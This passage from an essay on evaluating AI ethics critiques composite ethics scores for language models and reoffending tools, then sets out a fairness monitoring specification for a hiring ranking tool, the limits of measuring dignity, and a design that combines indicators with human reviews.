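| Command-R | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
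| Llama 2 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The order is plausible, since Llama 2's developer had published the most, but the gaps between the scores mean much less because they depend on the formula. The paper also gives a version that multiplies the parts instead of averaging them. With equal weights, Llama 2 would then score about 31 times as high as Command-R, rather than 1.7 times. The researchers also state that the ratings rest partly on their own judgement.

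Their second case study concerns tools that predict reoffending. They suggest a fairness cut-off of 0.8, below which a system is ethically unacceptable whatever its benefits. They estimate the fairness of these tools at 0.75, give or take 0.25, which is too uncertain to determine whether the tools meet the cut-off. They assign the same estimate to human decision-makers, because the evidence does not show which are fairer.

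The cut-off comes from the four-fifths rule, but it applies to a different quantity. The fairness score averages how close two groups are in their error rates and in the accuracy of decisions about them. Take the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 applicants. The shares of unqualified people selected were 20% and 5%, the shares of qualified people rejected were both 20%, and the shares of correct decisions were 80% and 92%:

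fairness = ½ × [½ × (0.85 + 1.00) + 0.88] = 0.90

The tool passes easily, although its impact ratio is 0.40. Either verdict may be defensible, but the same threshold means something different on another scale. Waters and colleagues present their definitions as illustrations and warn that such metrics only approximate contested ideas. The scores are most useful for making evaluators state what they are counting. They fail several of the requirements above for a general measure of how ethical a system is, including the requirement that its error be known.

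### A specification for the ranking tool

A narrower indicator can meet all nine. The following specification assumes an employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants a month. Another employer could choose differently for any of its numbers.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Harm and group | Women who could do the job lose interviews |
| Quantity | Women's interview rate divided by men's |
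| Standard | Equal rates, unless job-related qualifications explain the gap; chosen by two recruiters, an employment lawyer, a statistician and three job seekers |
| Data | The interview log, and applicants' own statement of their sex, which the employer stores separately |
| Baseline | The same ratio in the year before the employer introduced the tool |
| Window | Six months |
| Minimum sample | 600 applicants in each group; otherwise the window is longer |
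| Error | A 95% confidence interval beside every ratio, and the share of applicants who did not state their sex |
| Sensitivity check | A yearly test on an old list with a known gap added |
| Warning level | Below 0.90 |
| Stop level | Below 0.80, or earlier if a sequential test reaches its stopping point |
| Owner | The head of recruitment, who has the authority to suspend the tool |
| Response to a warning | Within ten working days, read 50 low-ranked applications from each group and check whether the gap arises in the tool's list or in the recruiters' choices |
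| Response to a stop | Suspend the tool within two working days, have recruiters read applications without names, and finish a review within four weeks |

The window and the levels have to fit together. The next table shows how often a six-month ratio would fall below each level, for different true interview rates.

| True rate for men | True rate for women | Chance of a ratio below 0.90 | Chance of a ratio below 0.80 |
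|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 24% | 89% | 50% |
| 30% | 20% | More than 99% | 96% |

With equal treatment, the employer would get a false warning about once every four years, which is tolerable when the response is to read 100 applications. The six-month ratio would cause a false suspension about once in 80 years, and the sequential test adds a risk of at most 5% over the whole monitoring period. The weak point is the case in the middle row, where women's true rate is exactly four-fifths of men's. The six-month ratio then leads to a suspension only half the time, so the employer has to take warnings seriously.

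The levels can also be expressed as numbers of interviews. If the men's rate is 30%, a ratio of 0.80 means that 600 women get 36 fewer interviews than they would at the men's rate, and a ratio of 0.90 means 18 fewer. The employer should report this shortfall beside the ratio.

A breach is a reason to look for a cause, but it does not prove discrimination. The specification is also useless to a small employer, because with ten women and ten men a month it would take five years to fill one window. Such an employer would do better to pool its data with others or rely on the paired test and a review.

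### Where dignity resists measurement

Suppose the employer tries to write the same kind of specification for dignity. The harm might be that rejected applicants feel like entries in a list. Rismani and colleagues describe self-report scales for a similar harm, which ask whether people feel objectified, or treated as less than fully human, when they deal with AI. But every measure of dignity and autonomy in their survey concerns the interaction between a user and the system's output. The ranking tool's users are the recruiters, and the applicants never see its output.

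The employer could send the applicants a survey instead. Suppose 149 of the 744 rejected applicants reply, and 45 of them say they felt disrespected. That is 30% of the replies, but if nothing is known about the rest, the share among all 744 could be anywhere from 6% to 86%. A higher response rate would narrow that range, but people's answers may still depend on things other than how the employer treated them. A warmer rejection letter could improve the result even if no one had read the applications. Carers whom the tool ranked last might report no disrespect because they do not know about the ranking.

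The specification fails at the threshold. A shortfall of 18 interviews can reasonably call for a milder response than a shortfall of 36. A rule that allows the employer to humiliate 5% of applicants but not 6% is much harder to defend. People also disagree about the standard. Some think it is degrading for software to reject anyone whose application no person has read, while others see nothing wrong with this if the applicant can get an explanation.

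Autonomy is somewhat easier to measure. As with the radiologists in Brescia, a high acceptance rate alone would not show that recruiters had stopped using their own judgment. Comparing how often they overrule good and bad rankings would be more informative, but someone has to judge which rankings were bad.

For dignity, the employer can measure the share of applicants asking for reconsideration who get a reasoned reply from a named person within ten working days. Respectful treatment plausibly requires such a reply, and this proxy has a clear numerator, an owner and a deadline. But it can reach 100% even if the named person sends everyone the same short reply, so assessing dignity also needs human judgement. Twice a year, a panel that includes former applicants could read 30 of these exchanges, talk to some of the people involved and record its reasons and disagreements. One degrading case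 would be enough to require a response, as with a negative anchor.

### Joining indicators and reviews

The dignity example combines a number with a panel. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *Ethical AI Governance*, found similar combinations when they reviewed methods for evaluating trustworthy AI. Questionnaires can cover many values but take a lot of time. Automated scoring is consistent, but many values have no metric. In several semi-automated methods, software calculates fairness measures while people set the thresholds or decide between conflicting measures. McCormack and Bendechache prefer this arrangement, partly because someone has to decide what is fair in each use.

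For the ranking tool, a combined design could work in four steps:

1. Before the employer starts using the tool, a review panel chooses the indicators, thresholds and responses, and lists the harms it could not measure.
2. Software calculates the indicators on schedule, and the owner responds to breaches.
3. A breach at the stop level, or a new model from the provider, leads to a review limited to what changed. If the model is new, the reviewers repeat the paired test and examine the rankings, but they do not reopen the findings on how recruiters answer complaints.
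4. Once a year, different people carry out an open review. They look for harms that nobody chose to measure, and they see the list of indicators only after they have written down their own concerns.

The open review is the step most likely to find the carers. Suppose 5% of low-ranked applicants have spent years caring for a relative. A random sample of 20 low-ranked applications would include none of them 36% of the time. A sample of 100 would include five on average, which might be enough for a reader to notice the pattern. The panel could then add an indicator that compares interview rates for people with and without a long gap in their work history. The employer would not need to ask for new personal information, because the application already shows the gap.

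A critic could object that this design inherits the weaknesses of both methods. A different first panel might have chosen other indicators and thresholds, so the numbers depend on the same unreliable judgement as any expert finding. Monitoring then repeats the panel's omissions every month, and managers may trust the panel's guesses more once they appear on a dashboard. The employer also has to pay for both methods, including the staff time that measurement takes. McCormack and Bendechache cite a study that found two common software toolkits for measuring bias needed too much human effort to be practical against age bias in job selection.

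The objection is right about the first panel's influence, but combining the two methods does not simply add their weaknesses together. Once the panel has fixed an indicator, a change of assessors no longer changes the result from one period to the next. The open review has a separate chance to find whatever the panel overlooked. Suppose monitoring misses 40% of serious problems and the open review misses 50%. If their omissions are independent, the two together miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. If the open review overlooks everything that monitoring overlooks, they miss 40%, and the employer has paid for a review that finds no additional problems. The benefit therefore depends on choosing reviewers who did not write the specification and who know things its writers do not, such as people the tool has rejected.
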